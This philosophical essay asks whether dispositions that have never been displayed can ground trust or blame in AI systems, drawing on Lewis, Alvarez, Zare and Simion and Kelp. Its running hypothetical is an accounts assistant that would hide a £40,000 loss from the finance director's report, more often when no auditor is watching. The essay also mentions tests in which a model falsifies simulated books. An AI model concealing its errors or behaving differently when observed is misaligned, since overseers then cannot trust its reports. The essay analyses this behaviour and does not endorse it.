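# Whether unmanifested dispositions can ground trust or blame in AI systems

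## What is a disposition that has never been displayed?

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water, and an irritable man is disposed to lose his temper over small things. Philosophers have used dispositions to explain colour, value and the mind. Other people constantly appeal to them too when they call someone honest or careless, since these words partly describe how that person tends to act. Such descriptions affect whom people trust and blame.

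People now attribute dispositions to AI systems too. Businesses use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, for work involving money and medical records. Situations where misconduct would do the most damage are rare, so a system may run for years without encountering one. Whether a tendency that has never been displayed can justify trusting, distrusting or blaming the system depends partly on what it means for such a tendency to exist.

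### Glasses, wires and packing

A wine glass is fragile, and its fragility is a disposition. A blow is the stimulus condition, which triggers the disposition, and the breaking is the manifestation. The blow breaks the glass partly because of some property of the glass, roughly the way its molecules hold together, which philosophers call the causal basis. Most everyday disposition words are less precise than this scheme, and "honest" is less precise than "fragile". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it is hard to say exactly what the manifestation of fragility is (shattering, splintering, or the collapse of a house of cards) or whether twisting should count as a trigger alongside striking.

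The obvious definition is that a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. In general, a thing is disposed to do M in circumstance C if and only if it would do M if C came about. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine held this view, known as the simple conditional analysis. It is appealing because it replaces a rather mysterious property with a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen in circumstances that have not come about.

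The philosopher David Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), rejected the analysis and credited the refutation to C. B. Martin. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a dead wire attached to a device, the electro-fink, that senses an approaching conductor and makes the wire live before contact. The analysis counts the wire as live because it would conduct if touched, but it is dead until the conductor arrives. A reversed device makes a live wire dead at the moment of contact, so the wire has the disposition until then but would never show it. A fink is a trigger that also creates or removes the disposition. Lewis observed that the reversed device could simply be a fast circuit-breaker.

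A mask stops a disposition from showing without removing it. A glass with packing inside survives being dropped, but it is still fragile, because the packing only keeps the impact from breaking it. Interference can also make an object seem to have a disposition it lacks. In Lewis's example, the Hater of Styrofoam tears up any styrofoam dish he hears someone strike, so the dish would break if struck even though it is not fragile.

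Some philosophers keep the simple analysis and give up these verdicts. Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass has the disposition to break when struck without packing, but not the separate disposition to break when struck. An earlier example from Lewis makes this sort of reply hard to accept. A sorcerer decides to protect one fragile glass from a production line. If anyone ever strikes it, he will cast a spell to toughen it before it can break, but until then he does nothing to it. The glass is exactly like the others from the line, and they are fragile, so it must be fragile too. The argument relies on the principle that things with the same internal make-up, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions.

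Lewis's repair uses that principle. A thing has a disposition when it has some internal property that would combine with the trigger to cause the response, if the thing kept the property long enough. This handles finks but not masks, since the packed glass keeps its structure and still does not break. For masks, Lewis instead described the trigger more exactly, as a blow without packing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is hard to reconcile with his principle, because an unpacked twin of the glass is disposed to break when struck.

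Manley and Wasserman replace the single "would" conditional with a test across many cases. On their account, a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the fully specified cases in which something strikes it. Fragility then comes in degrees, and a few cases in which the thing is packed or bewitched are not counterexamples. But Manley and Wasserman have to say how to count or weigh the cases, which is hard, especially as there are infinitely many.

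No analysis has won general acceptance, but the counterexamples show that what a thing is disposed to do can differ from what would in fact happen next. A well-packed glass may survive the post, which is what the sender cares about, but it is still fragile, and the person unpacking it needs to know that.

### Having a disposition without showing it

A glass can be fragile even if it never breaks. Independence is the thesis that a thing can have a disposition it never displays, called an unmanifested disposition. Nearly all philosophers accept it for physical dispositions. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific language tied closely to observation, came closest to doing without it. He proposed introducing the word "soluble" with a rule: if a thing is put into water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that never gets wet is soluble. Carnap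 accepted that result, but many other philosophers took it as a reason to look for a better rule.

The untouched glass may never break, so something other than its breaking ought to make it true today that the glass is fragile. D. M. Armstrong held that the glass's ordinary structure and the laws of nature together make it true. Others think that some dispositions, such as an electron's charge, are bare, meaning that no further property underlies them. But on almost any view, a glass's fragility has a causal basis, and so do a computer program's dispositions.

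People may be different. The philosopher Maria Alvarez holds the thesis of Dependence, that a person has a character trait only if they have displayed it in some way at some time.

### What a language model is disposed to do

Suppose a company uses a language model as an accounts assistant, with access to its ledger and bank account. The assistant pays invoices and sends the finance director a report every Friday. Its record after eight months is clean, but it has never caused a loss, so it has never had one of its own to report or hide. Suppose also that if it paid a £40,000 invoice twice, it would very probably book the second payment under sundry costs and leave it out of Friday's report. Nothing in the record distinguishes this assistant from one that would report the mistake.

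What that supposition amounts to is fairly definite. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The causal basis of its behaviour is its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed in ordinary use. For any sequence of tokens, the weights determine a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks the next token accordingly, adds it to the sequence and starts again. For a context x and a reply y consisting of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

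P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

The assistant's actions are text too, including the commands that post entries to the ledger. So the chance that it hides the loss in context x is the sum of P(y | x) over all replies y that would hide the loss.

The weights determine that chance even if nobody ever runs the model on x, much as n² + 1 has a value for numbers that nobody has squared. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of a hundred tokens, so nearly everything a model is disposed to do will never be displayed. Most of those inputs are gibberish, but some describe realistic situations, such as the Friday after a double payment.

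A language model has a disposition to hide losses only if its probability of doing so is high enough to matter over a range of contexts. A nonzero probability is not enough, because the standard formula gives every token a probability above zero, so every language model has some chance of hiding a loss. Manley and Wasserman's proposal fits this case rather well. One of its difficulties disappears, because a model with a limit on input length has only finitely many possible inputs, but the problem of weighting those inputs remains. For example, an assistant might hide its loss with probability 0.6 when nobody else is looking at the ledger and 0.02 when an auditor is. The overall probability for the same network is 0.31 if both situations count equally, and 0.54 if auditors look one week in ten.

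Researchers who test AI systems distinguish a model's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Two accounts assistants, for example, could be equally good at spotting a double payment but differ in whether they would mention it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines propensities as systematic tendencies in behaviour, such as biases or personality-like traits, and introduces tests for four of them, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge). Among systems of similar ability, differences in propensity led to predictable differences in task performance.

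This is a thin sense of "disposition", well short of a virtue or a vice. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026), a preprint, reserves the word "character" for a stable, integrated organisation of emotional dispositions. On Zare's account, a system with character must have stakes of its own, a continuous history and a self-model that ties that history to lasting values. A genuine value must also persist when nobody is there to approve, so an assistant that discloses a loss only when an auditor is watching has no commitment to honesty. One can accept this account and still want to know what the assistant would do with a loss. The answer might be reason enough to take the ledger away from it, even if it could never justify resentment.

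Masks and finks have counterparts in software. A company may run a filter that blocks certain replies before they reach anybody. The filter acts as a mask, like the packing around a glass, and the model underneath keeps its tendency. A service that switched to a different model at the first mention of a loss would be closer to a fink, like the circuit-breaker. The case is harder when further training has put the block inside the network itself. Choi describes an object with the brittle structure of a glass and an internal property that would destroy that structure at the first blow, and he denies that the object is fragile. Several philosophers disagree with him. If Choi is right, and if the point carries over from finks to masks as he thinks, then a model whose own weights reliably stop it from hiding losses has no disposition to hide them. If his critics are right, the model may have that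 disposition even though its weights prevent it from acting on it.

### Model, instance and character

"The assistant" can refer to several things. The model is the trained network, which may serve thousands of other customers. An instance is one run of the model, such as the session that wrote last Friday's report. The character is the person-like figure the outputs present, here a courteous bookkeeper, shaped in large part by the instructions the company places at the start of every session. Zare uses the word "character" differently. *The Artificial Self* includes instance, model and persona among many coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers another candidate, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a particular conversation, with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

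The choice of contexts affects whether a disposition belongs to the model or to a character it plays. *EigenBench* (2025), a comparative measure of how well models' behaviour fits given values, combined five models with five personas set by instructions, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one. The persona accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21 per cent, though milder personas would presumably have changed the split. Both the model and the character can have dispositions, because the instructions are part of the model's input. A character's dispositions are the model's dispositions in contexts that begin with that character's instructions.

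### Four meanings of "never displayed"

The accounts assistant has hidden no loss in eight months of work, so it has not displayed this tendency in ordinary use. It may still have done so in a test. Its developer may have placed it in a simulated company, let it cause a simulated loss and watched it falsify the books. This kind of test, called a counterfactual evaluation, puts a system in simulated or altered circumstances to learn what it would do there. There may therefore be a full recording of a disposition that no customer has seen.

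A stronger claim is that the tendency has never appeared in any run, including tests. The assistant is then like a glass that nobody has struck, even gently, to see what would happen. Ascribing the disposition to it requires Independence in full.

A tendency may also be present only in internal processing. Some of the many intermediate values that a network computes between input and output might amount to the start of a concealment that never appears in the output. Lewis noticed something similar about the circuit-breaker. When it cuts the current halfway, the wire never delivers its full shock, but it has displayed its disposition to begin the process. For psychological traits, the internal stage may even be the manifestation. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a dispositionalist theory on which wanting something means having a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances.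 These can include dispositions to form other mental states as well as to act. An unfinished start would display little of the assistant's trait if that trait is a disposition to conceal, but it could be the manifestation if the trait is a disposition to want concealment, provided that a network can want anything.

Finally, the tendency may have appeared only in another instance or in an altered version. Another firm's assistant, running on identical weights, may have concealed a loss. By Lewis's principle about duplicates, that is a reason to attribute the same tendency to this assistant, just as broken glasses from the same production line are a reason to call the surviving one fragile. But the two assistants match only in their weights, and may have different instructions and histories in their context. An altered version, one that researchers have retrained or whose internal values they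 have changed mid-run, is not a duplicate. The alteration may have revealed a tendency in the original, or it may have acted as a fink and created one.

### Trust, blame and what grounds them

To rely on something is to plan on its working as expected, as people rely on lifts. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, but it involves looking to the other party's honesty, goodwill or commitment, so that a failure can count as a betrayal and not just a breakdown. To blame someone is to hold them at fault and respond with an attitude such as resentment or lowered regard. The finance director clearly relies on the accounts assistant, but it is less clear that anyone can trust or blame the assistant in the full sense.

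A disposition can ground an attitude such as trust or blame by making it fitting, meaning that the attitude suits its object, as fear suits a bear. It can also ground the attitude by giving someone evidence that it is fitting. A bear asleep in a cabin makes fear fitting even for a walker who doesn't know it is there. Scratching behind the cabin door is evidence of a bear, but fear isn't fitting if the scratching comes from a harmless dog.

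If the accounts assistant would hide a loss, that fact may make the director's trust in it misplaced today, even though she doesn't know it. She can't observe a disposition that has never been displayed, so her evidence has to come from something else, perhaps from its causal basis, if anyone can read it, from duplicates of the assistant, or from what the assistant does in circumstances close to those that would trigger the disposition. People know in much the same way that the unbroken glasses in their cupboards are fragile.

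A tendency to hide losses might ground blame either as evidence that an assistant hid one or as something blameworthy in itself. Suppose £40,000 vanishes from the books and either of two assistants could have hidden the loss. If one of them hid a simulated loss in a test, that is some evidence that it hid the real one, but any blame would be for the real concealment. The test result doesn't help answer whether the tendency alone could make blame fitting in an assistant that never had a loss to hide.

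## Does a character trait have to be displayed before someone has it?

People who trust or blame someone usually have a character trait in mind, such as honesty or cowardice. If character traits are dispositions of the same kind as fragility, Independence holds for them too, and someone can be a coward without ever having shown it. Many philosophers class traits as dispositions, and they often assume that whatever is true of the dispositions of glasses and wires is also true of people's. Alvarez argues against this assumption in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?* (2017).

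### Alvarez's case for Dependence

A glass shows its fragility by breaking, while a character trait can show in what someone thinks and feels as well as in what they do. A generous person gives money away, notices when a friend is short of it and feels glad when the friend's luck turns. Thoughts and feelings also affect whether an action displays the trait. Someone who pays for everyone's dinner to impress a client hasn't displayed generosity. For Alvarez, behaviour displays a trait only if the right thoughts and feelings are present throughout it, though she tries to stay neutral on whether they cause it.

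This makes Dependence easier to satisfy than it first appears. A jealous man who never says or does anything jealous has still displayed his jealousy if he has felt it. The thesis rules out only traits that a person has never displayed, even in private thoughts or feelings.

Alvarez holds that displaying a trait is part of what having it consists in, and not just how other people find out about it. Imagine a librarian who has never been in danger but who, if her building caught fire, would go back in for her neighbours. On Alvarez's view she is capable of heroism but isn't heroic yet. Alvarez takes the same line on a case from the philosopher Stephen Mumford, about a person who has never been in a position to act bravely, or has been in one only while drunk. Mumford wonders whether there is any fact about this person's bravery. Alvarez thinks there is. The person isn't brave, though it may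 be true that she would have been in the right circumstances.

Suppose the building does burn and the librarian goes in. On Alvarez's view, her first brave act may have created her courage rather than revealed it. If she never shows courage again, Alvarez doubts that she is courageous, even though she acted courageously that night. But someone who has shown courage doesn't stop being courageous between displays, such as when she is asleep.

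An engineer can call a glass fragile without breaking it, because knowing the causal basis of its fragility is enough. Alvarez denies that this is true of character traits. If neuroscientists found a brain feature that courageous people share, and then found it in the librarian before the fire, they would have learned something about what she might do, but they could not yet call her courageous. Alvarez similarly argues that even an accurate statistic about the courage of some nationality wouldn't justify calling a particular member of it courageous if that person had never displayed courage. Presumably, finding a feature in a network's weights wouldn't justify attributing a trait to the network either, though it might help researchers predict what the network will do.

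Alvarez's remaining contrast is that a glass needs a trigger to break, such as a blow, while a kind man may write to his old teacher for no particular reason. Webber (2015), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, lists many traits that are not reactions to particular things, although he is not arguing for Dependence. Boisterous people are boisterous in most places, adventurous people look for novelty, and tenacious people stick to their commitments. Alston, in *Traits, Consistency and Conceptual Alternatives for Personality Theory*, adds traits of style, such as being methodical, which can show in anything a person does.

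The point about triggers supports Dependence better for some traits than for others. Someone who has gone forty years without a kind act, thought or feeling has had daily opportunities to be kind, so it is hard to see what a hidden kindness in him could amount to. Heroism, by contrast, requires danger, which many people never face. The absence of danger explains why the librarian has shown no heroism, so the claim that she isn't heroic has to rest on one's judgment about her case, and people's judgments differ.

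### Traits and records

According to an older theory, the summary view, a character trait is just a trend in what someone has actually done, thought and felt. It follows that someone must have displayed a trait to have it. The philosopher Stuart Hampshire defended this view in 1953. He held that a dispute about whether someone is generous is ultimately a matter of weighing some actual incidents against others.

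Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, turned the idea into a method for psychologists. They asked students to name acts that showed a given trait, such as dominance, and had judges rate how good an example each act was. The judges rated forbidding someone to leave the room as a very typical dominant act and walking ahead of everybody else as a marginal one. On this approach, calling Mary arrogant means that she has performed many arrogant acts over some period of observation, compared with a norm. We can use the count to predict more of the same, but it doesn't explain the behavior. If a dominant person takes charge after an accident, Buss and Craik would look for the explanation in something like genes or social roles.

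Alvarez holds that display is necessary for having a trait, but she doesn't endorse this reduction of traits to records. A trait can require display and still be a disposition that lasts between displays. She also notes the historical oddity that Hampshire thought traits were dispositions because they relied on actual incidents, and put solubility in a different category. Philosophers today treat solubility as the model disposition and argue about whether traits resemble it.

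Alvarez doesn't equate a trait with the number of times it has been displayed, so she avoids a flaw in simple counting. Suppose one accounts assistant has caused three losses and hidden them all, while a second has caused 300 and hidden four. The second has the worse count, although it hid little more than 1 per cent of its losses. An assistant that has never caused a loss scores zero, as does one that has caused 300 and reported them all, so a count alone can't distinguish restraint from lack of opportunity.

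Alston defines character traits by what a person would do given the opportunity. On his account, a very cooperative man is one who would comply with a large share of a representative range of reasonable requests. It is therefore contradictory to call him very cooperative and add that he rarely complies with reasonable requests. Abilities and needs differ because someone can have them and rarely display them. For example, a man can be a crack shot but hardly ever shoot, because he has no pistol or because shooting doesn't interest him.

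The contradiction arises only if people make requests, so it doesn't support Dependence, even though it may seem to make display part of the meaning of "cooperative". Under Alston's definition, a lighthouse keeper whom nobody ever asks for anything can be cooperative, as long as he would comply if asked. The definition does exclude a trait that regularly fails to show when there is an occasion for it.

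### The untested hero

In *Virtue as a Trait*, Miller distinguishes the summary view from two rivals, the conditional and dispositional views. Roughly, the conditional view identifies a trait with what someone would do, and the dispositional view identifies it with an underlying disposition to do it. Miller had objected to the summary view in an earlier book, *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014), because someone could surely be heroic without ever having had an occasion to show it. The philosopher Richard Brandt made a similar point in 1970 when he wrote that a person who has led a sheltered life may still be courageous.

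Brandt's theory of traits explains how a sheltered person could have courage without ever displaying it. Brandt took traits to be enduring desires and aversions, as Fileva explains in *Two Senses of “Why”*. Courage might then consist partly in caring more about other people than about one's own safety, and a person can do that without ever facing an emergency.

Alvarez replies that the only relevant evidence of the sheltered person's courage would be displays of characteristics suitably related to courage, such as fearlessness, independence or integrity, whether in action or in psychological tests. She takes this to support Dependence. But suppose the sheltered person once stood up to a bullying manager. If that counts as a display of courage, almost every adult has displayed courage, and Dependence rules out very little. If it counts only as a display of independence, it can be evidence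 of courage that the person has not yet displayed, which is what Brandt wanted.

Brandt's theory also has problems. Fileva points out that a desire to dominate may make one person aggressive and another manipulative, so the desire alone doesn't determine which trait someone has. She concludes that at least some traits involve behaviour as well as motivation. Other traits seem not to involve behaviour, and her example is a secret racist who never says or does anything racist. This case is a problem for any theory that defines traits by outward behaviour, but not for Alvarez's, because the secret racist has presumably had racist thoughts and feelings.

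David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that "virtue in rags is still virtue" while explaining why people go on admiring a good man whom misfortune prevents from doing any good. His example is a man in a dungeon or a desert, who can no longer act on his virtue. Such a man may have displayed it for decades before his imprisonment, so Alvarez can agree that he keeps it. But Hume's explanation could also support the untested hero, because he thought that people admire a character for what it tends to bring about, and a man born in the dungeon might have a character with the same tendency.

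Aristotle distinguished having a virtue from exercising it, and he allowed that someone can have a virtue while asleep. But he cared more about exercising it, and observed that the crown at the Olympic games goes to those who compete, not to the strongest people present. As Doris (2002) puts it in *Character and Consistency*, someone who had virtue but never exercised it would go through life without doing anything virtuous. Still, Aristotle's sleeper, like Hume's prisoner, is not an untested hero. Aristotle believed that people become brave by doing brave things, so anyone who has the virtue has already practised it.

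Whether someone can be a hero without ever being tested remains disputed, and ordinary speech supports both sides. People say that a war made a hero of someone, and they also say that it brought out the hero in him. Much depends on the purpose of the word. Someone choosing a partner for a dangerous climb wants to know how that person would behave, and an untested disposition to stay calm would do as well as a tested one if there were some way to be sure of it. Someone awarding a medal, however, needs an act to award it for. The view that a trait must be displayed is most convincing for words like "heroic", which give a person credit for something, and less so when the aim is to know what to expect.

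### How much a trait covers

One has to know which situations a trait covers to tell whether someone has displayed it. If a woman is fearless at sea but timid with her employer, it isn't obvious whether she has displayed courage in general or only courage at sea.

Doris proposes a standard for attributing traits that leaves the metaphysics aside. If a person has a trait, then in circumstances relevant to it they will behave accordingly with a probability well above chance. Doris recognises that this conditional can fail when something masks the trait, as when crippling shyness always stops a friendly person from acting in a friendly way. She may still be friendly, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever calls her so. He also gives more weight to behaviour in situations that make it difficult enough for people to differ. Chatting at a party where everyone chats is therefore poor evidence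 that someone is outgoing.

Doris believes that few people meet this standard for broad traits such as honesty. In a large study of schoolchildren published in 1928, Hartshorne and May found that children behaved honestly in one situation and dishonestly in another quite similar one. Webber summarises later experiments that also found that behaviour varied with the situation. People in a hurry were much less likely to help a stranger in distress. People were much more likely to obey an order to give someone high-voltage shocks if the experimenter was in the room than if he gave the order by telephone. Doris concludes that people mostly have local traits, which are stable over time but tied to particular kinds of situation.

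Others read the same evidence differently. *Virtue, Character and Situation* (Webber 2006) argues that the data favour local traits, such as "office-party-temperance", only on a crude behaviourist view of traits. Miller accepts that most people lack the traditional virtues and vices but, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Character and Moral Psychology*, holds that other broad traits often shape what they do. The dispute is largely over in psychology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* reports that very few psychologists would now accept the claims Doris's predecessors made.

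Alvarez says that her argument needs only local traits, but how broad a trait is greatly affects what Dependence implies. Suppose that the accounts assistant, in its eight months without a loss, has admitted forty small mistakes, such as mistyped dates. If honesty is one broad trait, and if a program can display it at all, the assistant has already displayed it, and reporting a £40,000 loss would be another instance. If honesty about trivial errors and honesty about expensive ones are separate traits, the assistant has displayed only the first. Dependence then implies that it lacks the second, even if it would report every expensive error.

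If traits were extremely narrow, Dependence would be absurd, because nobody could have a trait that applied to a new kind of situation. Extremely broad traits lead to false expectations, as Hartshorne and May found with honesty. A useful trait is narrow enough that its bearer behaves in much the same way across the situations it covers, and broad enough to cover some that have not come up. If an assistant often hides losses when alone but hardly ever in front of an auditor, "hides losses when nobody is looking" describes it better than "hides losses".

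A trait that broad always covers more than the behavior that has displayed it. When we call a sailor courageous because of how she acted in three storms, we are partly saying how she would act in a fourth. Hampshire would have disagreed, since he denied that such statements were predictions. But anyone who accepts Dependence without the summary view also needs undisplayed tendencies, and requires only that part of the tendency has already been displayed.

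### What it takes for an AI system to have a character

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, defines character as a set of stable behavioural dispositions that shapes how an agent deals with ethically significant situations (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026, *The importance of AI character*). This definition does not require the dispositions to be displayed. An AI that rigidly followed a fixed list of rules would have a character in this sense, and so would a group of AIs working together as one unit.

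MacAskill and Davidson give the example of an AI that manages logistics for a multinational company and notices a pattern of suspicious orders for DNA samples and laboratory equipment. An AI trained only to do its job does nothing, while one trained to be a good citizen contacts the authorities. The two might behave identically for years before the orders arrive, but under MacAskill and Davidson's definition their characters could differ throughout that time. This suits the definition's purpose, because MacAskill and Davidson want companies to choose an AI's character before rare and dangerous situations arise. They note that market pressure won't directly shape how an AI behaves in a constitutional crisis, because such crises are so uncommon. A company that waited for a first display would be too late. This is a reason to care about undisplayed dispositions, but it doesn't show that "character"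 is the right name for them, which MacAskill and Davidson stipulate.

Their definition also changes what counts as a mask, because it attributes character to the whole working system, including its standing instructions and any program that restricts its outputs. A filter that stops the model from hiding losses masks the model's disposition to hide them, but the assistant as a whole has no such disposition, because the filter is part of it.

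Zare sets a much more demanding standard, with three conditions for character. The first is regulatory embodiment. A system meets it if some of its internal variables affect whether it can keep going, and if changes in those variables reorganise what it attends to and does. The body need not be biological. A battery would be enough if the system's control processes responded to it. A sentence in the input stating that the battery is low would not normally be enough, because the system can ignore or contradict the sentence, while an empty battery stops it. Zare suggests that software could approximate this condition with a real limit on computing time, which applies whether or not the input mentions it.

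Temporal continuity requires more than stored records. The accounts assistant might be able to look up every entry it has made since January, but Zare would ask whether those episodes had changed how it evaluates things, even in sessions where nobody shows it the records. The integrated self-model has to keep track of the system's commitments and history, and the system's values have to be more than instructions that a new prompt can replace. Zare argues that these conditions are necessary but acknowledges not having demonstrated it. One can doubt, for instance, that honesty requires anything like a battery. On Zare's account, current language models don't have a character, so the accounts assistant is neither honest nor dishonest, whatever it has displayed.

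History matters to Zare's account in a way related to Dependence, though Zare doesn't state that thesis. A system without continuity may respond well at a given moment, but it can't become courageous or corrupt through its experiences. So the account requires the system to have a past. It also requires a fact about what the system would do, because a value must persist without approval.

Zare's account also separates a system's dispositions from its reading of the situation. In Zare's notation, what a system does at step t is

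aₜ = π(xₜ, ĉₜ)

where xₜ is the system's internal state, ĉₜ is its own estimate of the context, and π is the rule that leads from the two of them to an action. Two systems with the same π can act differently because one has misjudged the context. An assistant that would report any loss it recognised might mistake a double payment for two separate invoices and leave it out of Friday's report. The report would look just like a concealment, but it would display no tendency to conceal. Alston makes a similar allowance for people, suggesting that failing to comply with a request one never noticed shouldn't count against one's cooperativeness.

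Alvarez's conditions are hard for a language model to meet. If displaying honesty requires acting with the right thoughts and feelings, a model that has none could never display it, even if it confessed to a mistake every day. But she notes that some words for artefacts, such as "unreliable" and "temperamental", resemble trait words in at least some of the respects she discusses. A printer that has never jammed may be badly made, but it would be odd to call it temperamental. Such words may suit the accounts assistant better than "dishonest" does.

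The idea that a first act can create a trait also works differently for a model. On Webber's account, a trait is an attitude whose parts become more strongly connected each time the person applies it, so going into the fire may leave the librarian braver. But if the accounts assistant hides its first loss on Friday, its weights are the same on Saturday as on Thursday, though its stored records may differ. So if the concealment makes the model dishonest, it can do so only by supplying the display that Dependence requires, since it doesn't alter the weights.

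Dependence has a strange result if two firms run copies of the same model and only one copy has hidden a loss. It seems to make that copy dishonest and the other not, even though their weights are identical. A defender could say that some facts about a thing depend on its history and not its make-up, such as whether someone is a war veteran. Alternatively, the trait could belong to the model, in which case a concealment at either firm would count as a display for both. If traits belonged to instances instead, every new session would begin without any character.

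### Triggers and a program that waits for input

Alvarez's claim that traits need no special trigger seems to fail for language models. A person can do something kind unprompted, but a model computes nothing until it receives input, so it can display any trait it might have only after it receives input.

A model needs some input to display any trait, but it doesn't always need a particular kind. It may be methodical or long-winded in reply to almost anything, from a tax question to a request for a poem. These tendencies have no special trigger, even though the model must be running for them to show. Similarly, people have to be alive and awake to be kind, but being awake isn't considered the trigger of kindness.

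Many systems also run in a loop, with the program feeding the model's outputs and their results back to it as new input. Zare points out that a single pass through the network involves no development over time, which begins only with this loop. An accounts assistant whose program starts it every morning might check the ledger, notice that a supplier has changed its bank details and warn the director without anyone having asked about suppliers. The morning start sets the process going but doesn't include a request for a warning. Zare would also want internal variables that can redirect the system's attention and action without a prompt in words. That would bring it closer to a person who acts unprompted, though human acts presumably have causes too, and Alvarez claims only that those causes need not be of one special kind.

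Alvarez's point therefore holds for some of a model's tendencies but not for others. The assistant has had a chance to be careless with figures every working day for eight months, so if it never has been, there is little reason to think it has that tendency. But it can't act on a tendency to hide losses until there is a loss to hide. In that respect, the tendency is more like fragility than kindness, and Alvarez accepts that a glass can be fragile without ever having broken. Someone who agrees with her about character can refuse to call the assistant dishonest and still believe that it would leave a £40,000 loss out of Friday's report.

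## Can trust rest on a disposition that has never been called on?

Most fire extinguishers never put out a fire, and people sensibly rely on them anyway. People have to rely on their car's airbag without seeing it inflate first, because an airbag works only once.

People similarly count on a friend to take in their children after an accident, usually before any accident has happened. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, remarks in *Giving AIs safe motivations* that he can be quite confident his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, even if Bob has never had one. Insisting on a display first would also make it hard for trust to begin, because a new babysitter can't build a record until somebody trusts her for a first evening.

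These are good reasons to think that trust can rest on an undisplayed disposition, but the examples differ. The extinguisher's owner relies on it, and if it fails she will be alarmed but probably won't feel betrayed. Carlsmith trusts Bob in the full sense, but Bob has presumably displayed affection and good sense for years, just not in this situation. The accounts assistant is an artefact, like the extinguisher, but the finance director wants it to tell her the truth when the truth is awkward, which is closer to what people want from a friend.

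### Trustworthiness as a disposition to meet obligations

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) offers an account of trustworthiness meant to cover both people and machines. Governments and companies have published many lists of features that make AI trustworthy, such as safety, fairness and explainability, but Simion and Kelp complain that the lists come with no explanation of why a feature belongs on them. On their account, a trustworthy person or machine has a strong enough disposition to fulfil its obligations. An AI system is maximally trustworthy with regard to a task if and only if it has a maximally strong disposition to meet its obligations to do that task. The further it is from that maximum, the less trustworthy it is.

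When someone calls a system trustworthy without naming a task, the context determines which tasks matter and how strong the disposition has to be for each if the claim is to be correct. Suppose the accounts assistant pays invoices correctly 99.9 per cent of the time but has only a 40 per cent chance of reporting its own loss when nobody else is looking at the ledger. A colleague who only wants suppliers paid on time could correctly call it trustworthy, but the finance director, who needs to hear about losses, could not.

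Simion and Kelp derive a program's obligations from its functions, in the sense that a heart ought to pump blood. A thing's design function is what its designer intended it to do. Its etiological function is the beneficial thing that earlier members of its kind did, which helps explain why the kind still exists. Cutting is usually a knife's function in both senses. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function. A cancer-diagnosis program built to miss ordinary tumours works as designed, but it is less trustworthy than one that finds them, because finding tumours is part of why such programs exist.

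This account doesn't require the individual system to have displayed anything. A design function doesn't depend on success, and Simion and Kelp point out that the Museum of Failed Inventions is full of objects with design functions. An etiological function depends on past success, but it can be the success of other members of the kind, so a new knife has the function of cutting before it has cut anything. If Independence is true, the disposition to perform the function can also exist without being displayed. On this account, then, the extinguisher can be trustworthy while it hangs on the wall. Likewise, an accounts assistant that ought to report losses but would hide them is untrustworthy for that task from the day the company installs it.

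Never being called on doesn't count against a system either. Kelp and Simion (2024) reply to their critics in *Trustworthy AI* with the example of a satnav that nobody ever installs in a car. Its function is to guide drivers, but it breaches no obligation by never guiding any. It ought to guide them when it is working normally in normal conditions, and a satnav on a shelf isn't in normal conditions. Similarly, an assistant that has never caused a loss hasn't breached an obligation to report losses.

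### Systems that work well against their users

The critics mostly attack the link between functions and obligations. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, Carter (2023) discusses YouTube's recommender system, which its makers optimised to keep people watching. Researchers have linked it to the spread of conspiracy videos. If keeping people watching is its function, the better it does so, the more trustworthy it is on Simion and Kelp's account, and Carter thinks this can't be right. Simion and Kelp could avoid the result by counting only functions of representing the world accurately, such as identifying tumours or faces. But then AlphaCode, which DeepMind built to write useful computer code, could not be trustworthy either, and Carter sees no reason to class it with the recommender.

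Kelp and Simion choose to count all functions and accept the consequences. They say the recommender is trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing conspiracy theories, which is not one of its functions. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out the murders his boss orders, and who is trustworthy as a gang member even though his conduct is appalling.

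Rune Nyrup, another critic of Kelp and Simion, would derive an AI's obligations from the norms that ought to govern the social practice it takes part in. They reply that factory machines have also taken over human roles, yet it seems implausible that moral norms therefore apply to the machines. They think moral norms apply instead to people's decisions about whether and how to use the recommender.

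Kelp and Simion are right that people can be trustworthy in bad causes, but their reply makes the word "trustworthy" on its own much less useful to someone choosing a system. Suppose the vendor built the accounts assistant mainly to win renewals, and such assistants stay on the market because their Friday reports reassure finance directors. The assistant might then be working well when it leaves a £40,000 loss out of the report. Kelp and Simion could say that it is trustworthy for reassuring the director but not for informing her. She would need to know this before buying it, and the vendor is unlikely to tell her in a brochure.

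Dong-yong Choi (not the Choi who wrote about finks) objects from the opposite direction in *The Trustworthiness of AI*. He imagines two devices with equally strong dispositions to navigate vehicles, only one of which is obliged to. The other goes beyond its duty and seems at least as trustworthy. Similarly, if reporting losses isn't one of the accounts assistant's functions, then on Simion and Kelp's view it can't be trustworthy for reporting them, even if it would report every one.

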